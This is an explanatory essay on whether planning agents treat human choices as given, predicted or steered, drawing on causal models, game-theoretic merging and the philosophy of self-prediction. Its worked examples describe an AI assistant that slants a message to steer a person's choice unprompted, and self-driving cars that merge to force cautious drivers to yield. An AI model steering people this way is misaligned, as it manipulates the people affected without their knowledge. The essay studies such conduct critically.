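# How planning agents should model human choices: as given, as predicted or as something to steer

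## Three ways a planner can treat a person's choice

A planning agent, such as a delivery robot or an AI assistant that answers messages and keeps a calendar for its user, chooses actions by forecasting where each would lead. Much of what it has to forecast is other people's behaviour, which its own actions often change. A driver brakes because the robot edged forward, or a colleague picks the day that the assistant's message made sound convenient. The agent's designer has to decide how the forecast treats such choices. The agent can take a choice as given, like tomorrow's weather. It can predict how the person will respond and prepare for that. Or it can choose its own actions for their effect on what the person decides. Decision theory and the study of causation provide tools for distinguishing these treatments, and moral philosophers have long argued about the third.

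### World models and planning

The idea behind this kind of planning comes from psychology. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of external reality in their heads and use it to try out alternatives before acting. Five years later, Edward Tolman showed that rats that had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked.

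Engineers call this a world model, but they use the term loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) counts any learned representation that helps an agent understand its surroundings, predict them or act in them, so even programs that only predict how a video will continue qualify. A narrower definition suits planning better. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as an approximation, with bounded error, of the probability P(s′ | s, a) that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s. Because this probability depends on the action, a world model in this sense represents how the world will develop under each action the agent could take.

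A planner uses its model to simulate each candidate action or sequence of actions. For each candidate, it scores the possible outcomes by their value and averages the scores, weighted by probability. It then carries out the candidate with the highest average. In model predictive control, an engineering method that Zhu describes, the planner performs only the first action of the best sequence, observes what happens, and plans again from there.

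Planning models represent people in different ways. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), a survey of the classic methods, treats another agent's actions as "exogenous events", which happen with some probability and are beyond the planner's control. For example, mail may or may not arrive while a robot crosses a building. Newer work models people in more detail. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists a social world of beliefs, goals and norms alongside the physical, digital and scientific worlds that an agent may have to model. In *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained a model that takes each action an agent might perform, such as an offer in a negotiation, and lists several possible responses, with a probability and a value for each. The response to an offer depends on what the agent does, unlike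 the arrival of the mail.

### A small causal graph

Suppose an AI assistant has to arrange a meeting with a woman at another firm, on Tuesday or Thursday. It sends her a message about the two days, then books a room for one of them before she answers. The message can be neutral or slanted towards Tuesday. She picks Tuesday with probability 0.6 after the neutral message and 0.9 after the slanted one. The assistant scores 1 if the room matches her day and 0 if it does not, and loses 0.05 for the extra work if it slants the message.

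The causes run like this:

```
message  -->  her choice  -->  reward
message  -->  reward     (the cost of slanting)
booking  -->  reward
```

A structural causal model lets a planner calculate with such a drawing by giving each variable a formula that computes it from its direct causes and a noise term. For her choice, the noise term could be a random number between 0 and 1 that stands for everything about her week that the assistant cannot see. After a neutral message she picks Tuesday if the number is below 0.6, and after a slanted one if it is below 0.9. With this formula, the slanted message changes her day in three cases out of ten. Under another formula with the same two probabilities, slanting might move one person in ten away from Tuesday and four toward it, so the probabilities alone do not determine how many people's choices the message changes.

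Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model, and endogenous variables get theirs from other variables in the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains both with a gas grill. The knob and the igniter are exogenous, while the flame is endogenous because it depends on the gas level and the igniter. If somebody pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match, this intervention sets the flame's value from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. The meat cooks differently, but the knob stays where it was, because intervening on a variable can change its effects but not its causes. Setting a variable X to the value x in this way is written do(X = x).

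A planner needs the do-operator because an action can be evidence of things it does not cause. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gives the rule in a short note: Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, has a rational agent choose the x that maximises

EU(x) = Σ P(y | do(X = x)) · U(y),

where the sum runs over the outcomes y and U(y) is the worth of each. With the ordinary conditional probability P(y | x) in its place, patients would avoid the doctor in order to lower the chance that they are seriously ill.

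The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a numerical example in which a potassium deficiency that Cheryl cannot detect makes her likely both to eat a banana and to get a migraine. A banana is worth 1 to her and a migraine is worth −20. The chance of a migraine is about 0.65 on days when she eats a banana and about 0.12 on other days, so ordinary conditioning scores eating the banana at about −12 and abstaining at about −2.4. But the banana does not cause the migraine. Using the do operator instead, the chance of a migraine is 0.26 either way, so eating the banana scores −4.2 and abstaining scores −5.2, which makes eating it the better choice.

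The assistant could make the same mistake with old office records. If a human secretary slanted messages only to people she knew liked Tuesdays, the records would show people choosing Tuesday after slanted messages even if the slant had no effect. The 0.6 and 0.9 in the example are therefore do-probabilities, meaning the chances that the person chooses Tuesday when the assistant itself sets the message.

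### Given, predicted, steered

A planner that takes her choice as given uses a model with no arrow from the message to her choice. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) states the consequence formally using causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with an agent's decisions and rewards marked on them. A variable that is not downstream of the decision keeps the same probabilities under every policy the agent could adopt. So this planner puts the probability that she chooses Tuesday at 0.6 whichever message it sends. With Tuesday booked, the neutral message scores 0.60 and the slanted one scores 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55, so it sends the neutral message. (Booking Thursday would score 0.40 and 0.35.) A choice that is exogenous in this sense can still have causes inside the model, such as her calendar or an email from a colleague, as long as there is no path to it from the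 agent's own action.

A steering planner keeps the arrow and follows Pearl's rule exactly. The neutral message again scores 0.60, but the slanted one now scores 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85, so the planner sends it. The planner does this even though nobody wrote persuasion into its goal, because making her day easier to guess is one way to get a room on the right day.

The remaining planner predicts her choice without steering it. Its model includes the arrow and the 0.9 chance, but it scores both messages using the chances she would have after the neutral one, the baseline. The neutral message scores 0.60 and the other scores 0.55, so the planner sends the neutral one. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes this kind of scoring for parts of the world that deliberate influence can easily harm, such as people's political beliefs.

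| Her choice is | Chance of Tuesday used to score the slanted message | Neutral | Slanted | Message sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| taken as given | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.55 | neutral |
| predicted | 0.6, though the model has 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.55 | neutral |
| steered | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.85 | slanted |

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) makes it a design principle for agents to plan with a model they know is inaccurate. The agents learn one model of the real world and build a second, deliberately different one from it. They find the best action in the second model and perform it in the real world. Because the design separates what an agent believes from what it uses for scoring, an engineer can change the scoring without making the agent know less about the real world.

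A planner that predicts her choice without trying to steer it can still influence her. Farquhar and his co-authors point out that an agent trained their way may still affect the protected part of the world as a side effect. Suppose the slanted wording came from a ready-made template and reduced the work by 0.05 instead of adding to it. The predicting planner would score the slanted message at 0.65 and send it, and her chance of picking Tuesday would rise to 0.9, just as it would if the planner had been trying to raise it.

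This differs from steering in the reason for the action, which can be tested. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines an agent's intentions by how its behaviour would adapt if someone changed the environment in relevant ways. In its example, a recommender system can keep a user watching with either content the user prefers or addictive content, and the relevant change is to a user whom addictive content does not tempt. In the meeting example, the equivalent change is to a woman who picks Tuesday with probability 0.6 whatever she reads. The steering planner's slanted message would then score 0.55 against 0.60 for the neutral one, and the planner would switch, which shows that it slanted the message to influence her choice. The planner with the template would keep slanting, because its slanted message would still score higher, at 0.65 against 0.60. In the original case both planners send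 a slanted message, so the woman who receives it cannot tell them apart.

### The price of taking a choice as given

So far, the planner that takes her choice as given and the planner that predicts it have acted identically. The second planner's extra knowledge becomes useful when the assistant's own actions depart from the plan. Suppose the assistant mistakenly sends a message slanted towards Thursday, which makes her choose Thursday with probability 0.9, and it still has to book a room. The planner that takes her choice as given assumes the assistant's messages can't affect it, so it still gives Tuesday a probability of 0.6. It books Tuesday and succeeds with probability 0.1. The predicting planner takes into account the message that was actually sent, so it books Thursday and succeeds with probability 0.9. This doesn't steer her, because the booking has no effect on which day she picks.

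The first planner's model leaves out only the planner's own influence. It could have allowed for the Thursday message if a colleague had sent it. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, call an agent grounded when its model is right about the effects of every decision open to it, so this planner is not grounded. If its model causes one such mistake in every twenty meetings, the average loss is 0.04 per meeting (0.05 × 0.8). Both planners that send the neutral message lose more by declining to slant it, giving up 0.25 each time compared with the steering planner.

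Ignorance of this kind may also be hard to preserve in a very capable agent. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent which does well enough at goals with many successive steps must have learned a model of its environment, in the sense that anyone who could query its policy could work out the transition probabilities from its choices. If the agent comes within a fraction δ of the best possible success rate on all goals of up to n steps, the error in a probability P is at most

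√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.9, a flawless agent and goals of up to 19 steps, that comes to 0.1. The theorem does not cover an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action. The proof also assumes a finite, fully observed environment whose probabilities never change. A world with people in it fits that description poorly, so the theorem does not settle the matter for assistants. Still, it suggests that a designer who wants a capable agent to leave people's choices alone should work on the scoring rather than rely on the agent not noticing its influence. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which presents a related theorem about causal models, compares such agents with a thermostat, which holds its temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay fixed. An agent that kept succeeding after those mechanisms were changed, as they are in a small way when a message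 is sent by mistake, would need to track what each one does.

### What "free choice" means here

All three models give the woman's choice a probability, and in two of them the formula for her choice includes the assistant's message. She can still choose freely, which here means deciding for her own reasons, as she does when she looks at her week, considers the message, and settles on a day. This definition leaves open whether those reasons have causes from before her birth, and whether that would matter.

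"Exogenous" does not mean "free". Everitt and colleagues use exogenous variables for whatever a model leaves unexplained, which can include a coin toss. "Intervention" does not imply freedom either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes it as a suitably exogenous causal process with no essential connection to human action. A planner that follows Pearl's rule treats its own action as an intervention, cut off from prior causes, and treats the person's choice as the output of a formula. If the person had her own assistant planning around the first planner, that assistant would treat its own action as the intervention and the first planner's action as the output of a formula. The labels depend only on whose decision is under deliberation.

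Three questions follow. The first is how accurately a model can forecast what people will choose, especially in response to something the agent has not yet done. Tests of Centaur, a language model that researchers fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments, show why those responses are harder to forecast. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found that Centaur predicted a person's next choice about as well as a specialised model when it had the person's real choices up to that point. When it had to generate whole runs of choices by itself, it behaved quite unlike people and sometimes failed to adapt at all after the rewards had switched. A planner's trial runs also require the model to generate choices by itself. A newer model, *Cross-Centaur* (2026), does better than Centaur on unfamiliar kinds of task, but it still does worse on them than on familiar ones.

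Forecasting responses seems to help an agent. Pham and colleagues' model had the best average performance on 13 of 15 measures across five simulated social environments. In *Social World Models* (2025), agents did better in most of the pairings tested, including competitive ones, when they predicted the social situation a candidate action would produce before choosing a response. But an agent that chooses its words by the replies they are likely to draw is steering, in the sense defined above, so we can't tell from these results how much of the gain would remain if the agents could only prepare for other people's choices.

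The last question is what the planner owes the person. The steering assistant in the example has an accurate model and the highest score, and the woman gets a room on the day she picked. But the score of 0.85 doesn't measure whether she would mind learning how the assistant chose its wording.

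## Other people's choices in games and on the road

The woman in the meeting example reacted to the assistant's message without trying to predict what the assistant would do next. Drivers constantly try to predict what other drivers will do. When a car needs to merge, its best move depends on whether the driver in the next lane makes room, and her best move depends on whether the car moves over. Game theory is the mathematics of such situations, in which each participant (a "player") has goals and the result depends on what everyone does.

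### A merging game

Suppose a self-driving car wants to merge ahead of a driver who is coming up beside it. The car can go or wait, and she can go or yield. Each cell gives the car's payoff first and hers second.

| | Driver yields | Driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| Car goes | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |
| Car waits | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

If both go they crash, and if both hold back they waste time.

A car that takes the other driver's choice as given needs only a probability for it. Suppose drivers on this road have gone half the time, and the car's model uses that figure whatever the car does. Going is then worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−10) = −3.5 and waiting is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so the car waits. Going is better only if the forecast chance that she yields is above 11/14, about 0.79.

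Game theorists want a forecast not only to match past traffic but also to stay right once the driver learns how the car uses it. The forecast of 0.5 doesn't stay right, because a driver who knows that the car will wait does best by going every time. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody can gain by changing their own strategy while the others keep theirs. Each player takes the others' strategies as given and is right about them. The merging game has two equilibria without randomness, one in which the car goes and the driver yields and one in which the car waits and the driver goes. In a third, each holds back with probability 11/14, so both hold back 62% of the time and they crash about 5% of the time. Each then earns 0.21 on average, which is less than the 1 that the player who gives way earns in the other two. The definition of a Nash equilibrium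 doesn't determine which of the three will happen.

In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) moves first, and the other (the follower) sees the move and makes her best response. The leader predicts the response to each possible move and chooses the move with the best result for itself. Suppose the car leads. If it goes, the driver gets 1 by yielding or −10 by going, so she yields and the car gets 3. If it waits, she goes and the car gets 1. The car therefore goes. If the driver could commit first, she would go and get the 3 instead.

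Engineers use both kinds of game for merging. *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets up a table much like the one above, with a probability of yielding for each side. The table stays small because the car plays only against the vehicles next to it in the queue, and the model assumes that their drivers change speed but not lane. The survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a Stackelberg model for dense traffic in which the merging car leads. The car merged efficiently in simulation, but this approach needs a reliable model of how followers respond.

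### When leading is steering

The leading car is steering the driver's choice, because it goes in order to make the driver yield. The test from the meeting example confirms this. If the driver yielded half the time whatever the car did, the expected value of going would fall from 3 to −3.5 and the car would wait.

A leader can also move first without steering. Suppose the driver has already slowed down and flashed her lights, and would yield with probability 0.95 even if the car held back. At that probability, going is worth 2.35 and waiting is worth 0.05. Nosing forward might raise her chance of yielding to 1, but the car would go even without that increase.

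Predicting the driver's choice without steering it is harder here than in the meeting example, where the planner scored both messages using the choice the woman would make after the neutral one. On the road, the natural baseline is that the car waits, in which case the driver goes. For the car, going then scores −10, so it never merges ahead of anyone. If the designer instead picks nosing forward as the baseline, the driver yields, going scores 3 and the car always merges. The designer therefore decides in advance who gives way by choosing the baseline.

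Taking a strategy as given also differs from taking a choice as given. When the driver can see the car's move, her strategy is a rule, such as "yield if the car goes, go if it waits". A car that treats this rule as fixed can still change what she does by choosing its own move. She might instead adopt the rule "go whatever the car does". The car's best reply is then to wait, and this pair is also a Nash equilibrium. But her rule includes a threat she would not want to carry out, because she loses 10 if she goes after the car has gone. A Stackelberg leader ignores such threats because it expects her to respond in whatever way is best for her once it has moved.

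### The freezing robot

Robots that take people's movements as given can get stuck. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) describes the "freezing robot problem", which he and Andreas Krause had written about in 2010. Once a crowd is dense enough, the planner classifies every path ahead as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes pointless detours, even though a way through usually exists.

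The planner grows less sure of each person's position the further ahead it looks, until the places where somebody might be cover the whole floor and it can find no safe path. Trautman argues that even perfect forecasts of each individual would not guarantee a path. People get through crowds by adjusting to each other. If they walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, a planner that knows each person's path exactly still finds no gap, because the gap opens only when they make room.

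Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. A wheeled robot had to travel six metres through whoever was there, usually between five and thirty people, and the team completed 488 runs over about three months. Their planner starts with a separate forecast for each person and one for the robot itself. It multiplies these together and then marks down every combination of paths in which two of the walkers come too close:

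p(r, f₁, …, fₙ) ∝ ψ(r, f₁, …, fₙ) · p(r) · p(f₁) ⋯ p(fₙ),

where r is the robot's path, the f's are the people's paths and ψ is the penalty for closeness. In the most probable combination, everyone bends their path a little. The robot takes the first step of its own path in that combination and then replans, as in model predictive control.

The researchers counted a run as unsafe if the robot came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. An operator then stopped the robot. A planner that forecast each person separately was unsafe in 63% of 126 runs, often because it crept along the walls to keep clear of the crowd. The joint planner was unsafe in 28% of 89 runs, and in 19% of 108 runs when it also had a model of where people were heading. The planner with separate forecasts had that model too, so allowing for how people and the robot adjust to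 each other seems to have mattered more than knowing where each person wanted to go. A simple planner that drove straight ahead and slowed for people never had to be stopped, but it could make no progress in crowds above 0.55 people per square metre. People steering the robot by remote control did better than all the planners.

The operator walked near the robot for safety and probably affected the crowd, though this was true for every planner. People also had to notice the robot before they could make room for it. The first version was nearly invisible in crowds, so the team gave it a torso, a head and a sun hat.

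The joint planner doesn't fit neatly into any of the three treatments. It relies on people making room but doesn't search for moves that will make them do so. It forecasts the robot's path along with everyone else's and then follows the forecast, whereas Pearl's rule would treat the robot's path as an intervention.

### Cars that plan through a driver's reaction

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a planner that does search for such moves. Cars that predict other drivers' paths and then keep out of the way, they argued, drive defensively and are hard for others to read. Their car leads a Stackelberg game that lasts a few seconds. If u is the car's plan and h*(u) is the driver's best response to it, the car chooses the u that maximises its own reward R(u, h*(u)). To find it, the planner calculates how R changes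 as the plan changes:

dR/du = ∂R/∂u + (∂R/∂h) · (dh*/du).

The first term is the direct effect of changing the plan. The second is how much the car gains by changing what the driver does. In this setting, the two kinds of game differ only in the second term. If a designer deletes it and keeps updating the forecast of her response, the planner can settle only where neither side gains from a small change of its own, which is the condition for a Nash equilibrium, at least locally.

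The planner needs the driver's reward function to compute h*. The researchers estimated it with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's rewards from their behaviour. Ten licensed drivers then encountered the car in a simulator. When the car's reward included slowing the driver down, it merged in front of her, and drivers went significantly slower than in the control runs. When it was rewarded for moving the driver sideways, it blocked two lanes and drivers shifted towards the third. At an intersection, the car backed up slightly, and significantly more drivers went first. These tests explicitly rewarded the car for influencing drivers, so they show that steering works on real people, at least in a simple simulator. In simulations with a modelled driver, a car rewarded only for reaching its own goal quickly also merged in front of her.

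Later work added probing. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), the car inches into an intersection to find out whether the other driver is attentive, and it learns significantly more than a car that only watches. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) combines probing and steering in simulation. The car first tests how fast a driver wants to go. If she wants to go fast, it brakes in front of her as the widest gap in the next lane approaches, and she changes lanes.

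A single plan can also model different people's choices in different ways. In *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018), self-driving cars rearrange traffic to fit more vehicles on the road. Each car accounts for its influence on one human driver and treats everyone else's actions as fixed. The paper acknowledges that a car maximising its own reward can implicitly "manipulate" a driver's actions.

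### Whether such cars exploit caution

The leading car in the merging game gets 3 because the driver would rather brake than crash. She gets 1, but would have had 3 if the car had waited. The total is 4 either way, so by going first the car only moves 2 points from her to itself. A driver who never braked would keep her 3, so the loss falls on careful drivers. Probing makes this worse because it lets a car find out who will brake.

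One reply is that people drive this way too. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* points out that drivers change lanes by nudging into the next one so that the cars there slow down. A car that never did this could sit at the end of a busy ramp for a long time, holding up everyone behind it. Influence can also benefit the other driver, as when the car backs up to let her go first. These replies show that some influence is acceptable, but not how much a car may inconvenience a driver for its own benefit.

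*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) tries to address this by making the planner count the inconvenience it causes the other driver, measured against how well off she could have been. In the merging game, she loses 2 if the car goes. If the car gives her loss a weight w, going is worth 3 − 2w and waiting is still worth 1, so the car waits whenever w is above 1. A model of human driving with a term of this kind also predicted real drivers' paths significantly better than one without it, which suggests that people make some allowance for the trouble they cause. But the weight is hard to set. Learning it from human driving would capture how people drive, which might not be how a car should drive.

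In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) tested how drivers experience an adapted version of Sadigh and colleagues' planner in a virtual reality merging task. Twenty people drove in pairs for forty trials each. The researchers told them that the other participant was always driving the other car, but in half the trials the planner was driving it. Collisions happened in about 3% of trials with the automated car and 1% of trials between people, a difference that was not statistically significant. But drivers spent significantly longer watching the automated car, and they felt safe less often at the end of the merge. Thirteen of the twenty noticed that cars of different colours behaved differently, and one described the automated ones as "aggressive, reckless". Seven of the thirteen became more cautious around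 them, and one reported letting them go ahead.

We would expect this pattern if the objection is right, though the planner's tuning may partly explain it. Scarì and colleagues had to reset the weights in the planner's reward to suit their simulator, which also had no rear-view mirrors. Some participants complained of jerky or unpredictable driving, which a planner could improve while still influencing them.

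*Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a car designed to respond to the other driver in familiar ways, based on data about how people behave at intersections where it is unclear who should yield. In a virtual-reality simulator, people had better experiences with this car than with cars that always yielded or never yielded.

### A driver with goals of her own

*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) groups other vehicles and pedestrians with the weather, as things a self-driving car cannot control but has to anticipate. A planner can model another driver as it would the weather, as a chance event with a table of probabilities, or as someone who makes decisions to achieve a goal.

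Multi-agent influence diagrams do the latter. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, credit Daphne Koller and Brian Milch with introducing them, as the first combination of Pearl's kind of causal model with game theory. Each player has decision nodes and payoff nodes of their own. For the merging game the arrows are:

```
car's move                 -->  driver's move   (she sees the car)
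car's move, driver's move  -->  car's payoff
car's move, driver's move  -->  driver's payoff
```

The driver's node has no probability table. The solver works out which rule would give her the best payoff, given what she can see when she decides. With the first arrow in place, the solver can find her best reply to each of the car's moves and then pick the car's move, which gives the Stackelberg answer. Without that arrow, neither decision can be solved before the other, and the game again has its original three equilibria. Splitting a large diagram into smaller games in this way makes equilibria quicker to find.

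This changes the plan when circumstances change. Suppose a new hedge hides the ramp, so the driver can no longer see the car nose forward. A table compiled from old traffic would still show her yielding when a car noses forward. In the diagram, the designer removes the first arrow, which changes the forecast of her behaviour.

Structural causal games combine these diagrams with structural causal models, so a planner can also ask what an intervention would do, or what the driver would have done if the car had behaved differently. In a game, the answer depends on whether the players learn of the intervention before they commit themselves. In one equilibrium, the car waits and the driver goes. If a fault makes the car go after she has committed herself, they crash and each loses 10. If a warning light tells her in advance that the car will go, she yields, and the payoffs are 3 and 1. A fixed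 probability table gives the same prediction in both cases, because it doesn't include her reason for going.

The driver's payoff node also lets the planner record how much worse off a plan leaves her, which is information the car needs to drive courteously. But a planner acting as leader uses the same node to work out what will make her yield, so modelling a person's goals can help a car to be considerate or to push her around more effectively.

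### How far people follow the model

A leader needs an accurate forecast of the follower to plan well. If waiting is worth 1 and a crash is worth −10, going is better only when the driver yields to the car with probability above 11/13, or about 0.85. If a crash is worth −1,000, the threshold rises to 0.998, and going is a mistake if even one driver in 400 fails to yield. Real cars can do better than this all-or-nothing choice by edging forward, watching and pulling back if the driver keeps coming.

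Many researchers replace the perfect best response with a noisy one, in which the probability of each action is proportional to exp(β × payoff). The higher β is, the more reliably the person picks the better option. With β = 1, the driver in the merging game almost always yields to a car that noses forward. With β = 0.1, she yields with probability 0.75. Going is then worth about −0.25 to the car and waiting about 0.57, so the car waits. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so the decision depends on β, which someone has to estimate from data.

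Sadigh and colleagues made strong simplifications in 2016. They learned the reward function from one person's driving and applied it to everyone. They also assumed that a driver can foresee the car's plan for the next few seconds and responds to it without trying to influence the car in return. They made these simplifications because solving the full game between driver and car takes far too long, and people don't calculate equilibria in everyday life. But they expected the model to fail in adversarial situations, and some drivers won't brake when a car merges in front of them. To handle differences between drivers, they have the car probe each driver, so that it can revise its estimate of that driver during the encounter.

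It is less clear whether probing works with people who adapt to the car over many encounters. Five of the thirteen drivers who noticed a difference in the virtual-reality study said they took the initiative, for example by speeding up to get in front of the automated cars. They were reacting to what those cars had done in earlier trials, which a reward function made up of speed, lane position and distance from other vehicles doesn't take into account. Scarì and colleagues also point out that the simple driver models common in this field, including reward maximisation, misrepresent how people drive. Researchers often test new planners against simulated drivers based on those models, and these tests can't show what happens when a real driver behaves differently.

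## Whether a free choice can be predicted, and whether predicting it is disrespectful

More realistic driver models would make a car's forecasts more accurate, but some philosophical objections would apply even to perfect forecasts. Spohn and Levi argued that people can't sensibly assign probabilities to their own choices while making them, which might suggest that free choices don't have probabilities. Other philosophers object that forecasting somebody's free choice fails to treat her as a person.

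### Probabilities for one's own options

In 1977 Wolfgang Spohn argued that someone deciding what to do can't sensibly assign probabilities to her own options. Isaac Levi defended the same view from 1989 and gave it the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002) distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the thesis. In the weak version, a woman choosing between red and white wine can't yet be certain which she will order. In the strong version, she can't even think that she is 70% likely to order the red.

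The main argument for the strong version is about bets:

1. A person's probability for an event is her fair betting rate, meaning the price of a bet divided by its prize when she would as happily buy the bet as sell it. If she would pay or accept 90 for a bet that pays 200, her probability is 0.45.
2. If the event is something she can do herself, she can win the bet by doing it.
3. Whether she should take the bet therefore depends on her net gain (the prize minus the price), whatever the ratio between them.
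4. So she has no fair betting rate for her own act, and hence no probability for it.

Rabinowicz illustrates this by supposing that the woman prefers white and would switch to red only for a gain of more than 4. If a bet on red costs 10 and pays 15, she gains 5, so she takes the bet and orders red. If it costs 4 and pays 6, the ratio of payout to cost is the same but she gains only 2, so she refuses the bet and orders white.

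Levi's version combines the order and the bet into a single decision. If she prefers white, she loses nothing by taking a bet on white that costs as much as it pays, as long as she also orders white. Her betting rate for white is therefore 1, which means she is certain she will order it. But Levi holds that something she is certain she won't do is not an option, so red is no longer an option. The principles of rational choice, which are supposed to separate good options from bad ones, then have nothing left to exclude. Levi avoids this result by denying that she should assign probabilities to her options.

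Rabinowicz replies that someone considering a bet that she will order white might doubt whether she would go through with the order after betting. Similarly, a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may want to swerve and accelerate, but he shouldn't accelerate if he isn't sure he will swerve. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, answers that this doubt cannot arise if betting and ordering white are a single option that she can simply choose.

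A better reply is that betting rates don't always measure probabilities. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek says he is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If somebody offered him a million dollars for doing so, he would lie awake worrying about it and his confidence would drop. The bet would change the confidence it was supposed to measure, but he had that confidence before anyone offered the bet. Bets on one's own choices have the same defect. Rabinowicz describes an arrangement that would avoid it in principle. The woman commits herself to a bet at a fixed price without any idea whether she will have to buy or sell it, so the bet gives her no new motive to order either wine. If she judges such deals by their worst case, she will accept only when the price divided by the prize equals her probability.

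Levi acknowledges that his argument depends on equating probabilities with betting rates. He thinks any other probabilities for one's own options would be useless in deliberation, and Spohn makes a similar point. James Joyce, a decision theorist who rejects the thesis, agrees that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always a fallacy. Pearl's rule is consistent with that, since it needs no probability for the action itself. But Joyce doesn't think the fallacy is a reason to ban probabilities for one's own options. Rabinowicz suggests they can be useful, because someone who knows she is unlikely to choose an unattractive option can spend less time thinking about it.

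Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, defend a narrower version of the thesis. If you ask someone whether she believes it is raining, she considers the weather, not her own psychology. Similarly, if a guesthouse owner asks a guest who is still deciding whether she expects to order toast today, the guest considers whether to order it. She could use her habits to forecast tomorrow's order, but not to settle what to order today. In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price argue that Joyce's dispute with Levi is mostly about words, because Joyce counts a partly formed intention as a kind of belief about what one will do. They say both sides agree that, while deciding, people may ignore evidence about what they are likely to do.

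Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, agrees that "will I?" and "shall I?" are different questions and that different reasons bear on them, but she thinks a person can answer one while still working on the other. Suppose your best friend is sure that you will adopt a child, and you trust her judgement. You expect to adopt, but you haven't decided, because you don't yet see the reasons as she thinks you will. As you come to see them that way, you grow more confident in her forecast. Cases like this make the strong version hard to believe. People can forecast their own choices, though the forecast doesn't normally give them a reason to choose either way.

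### Why observers can still predict

Even if the strong version were true, people could still predict what others will choose. A colleague who bets on which wine the woman will order doesn't make the choice himself, so the ratio of cost to payout matters again. If a bet on red costs 4 and pays 6, he should take it only if he thinks the chance of red is at least two-thirds. Levi accepts this, and also lets people predict their own later choices. Hájek adds that if free will ruled out probabilities, it would rule them out for observers too, since they also regard the person as free.

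There is a complication for planners that influence the choices they predict. Rabinowicz points out that the strong version also applies to any event whose probability depends on what the deliberator does. In the meeting example, where slanting the message raises the chance of Tuesday from 0.6 to 0.9, suppose the assistant put the woman's overall chance of picking Tuesday at 0.75 while it was still choosing a message. That would imply a probability of slanting it:

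(0.75 − 0.6) / (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.5.

An assistant that isn't allowed to assign a probability to its own message can't assign an overall probability to her choice either. But it doesn't need one, because it scores each message separately.

### Showing people the forecast

Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, argued in 1960 that a forecast can be correct for everyone except the person it is about. Suppose brains are deterministic, and a scientist with a complete description of the woman's brain works out that she will choose Tuesday. Observers would be right to believe the forecast. But beliefs depend on the state of the brain, so if she reads the forecast and believes it, her brain changes and the description behind the forecast is no longer accurate. If she doesn't believe it, the forecast may be correct, but its accuracy depends on her disbelief.

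The scientist could try to correct for this by calculating a forecast that will be accurate if she believes it. She would then be right to believe it, but she wouldn't be wrong to disbelieve it, because her disbelief would make its description of her brain inaccurate. By contrast, anyone who accepts the theory and data behind an eclipse forecast has to accept the forecast. MacKay concluded that, until she decides, she doesn't have to accept any forecast of her choice in this way. He thought this made her free in a real sense, even if physics determines what she will do.

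MacKay's argument works best for a complete description of a brain, because any new belief would change the brain. A forecast of only the choice can stay correct after the person reads it. If one of the drinks on offer were a shot of petrol, a forecast that the woman won't order it would be correct whether or not she believed it, and she would be wrong to doubt it. The friend's forecast about the adoption would also stay correct. So MacKay's argument applies to forecasts of choices only when learning of the forecast could change what the person does.

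Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, describes a machine that predicts people's actions with 99% accuracy when they can't see its predictions. Bob, a rebel, doesn't do something if the machine shows him a probability of 50% or more that he will, and does it if the probability is lower. Any probability it shows him is therefore misleading. Askell identifies three assumptions that can't all be true: that a process exists which can accurately predict any other, that someone like Bob can always defy a prediction, and that the two can be combined. The halting problem in computer science has a similar structure, and there the assumption of a perfect predictor fails. Askell is willing to accept that some predictions are impossible in Bob's case too, and she doesn't find this very worrying, because in such cases the prediction affects what it predicts.

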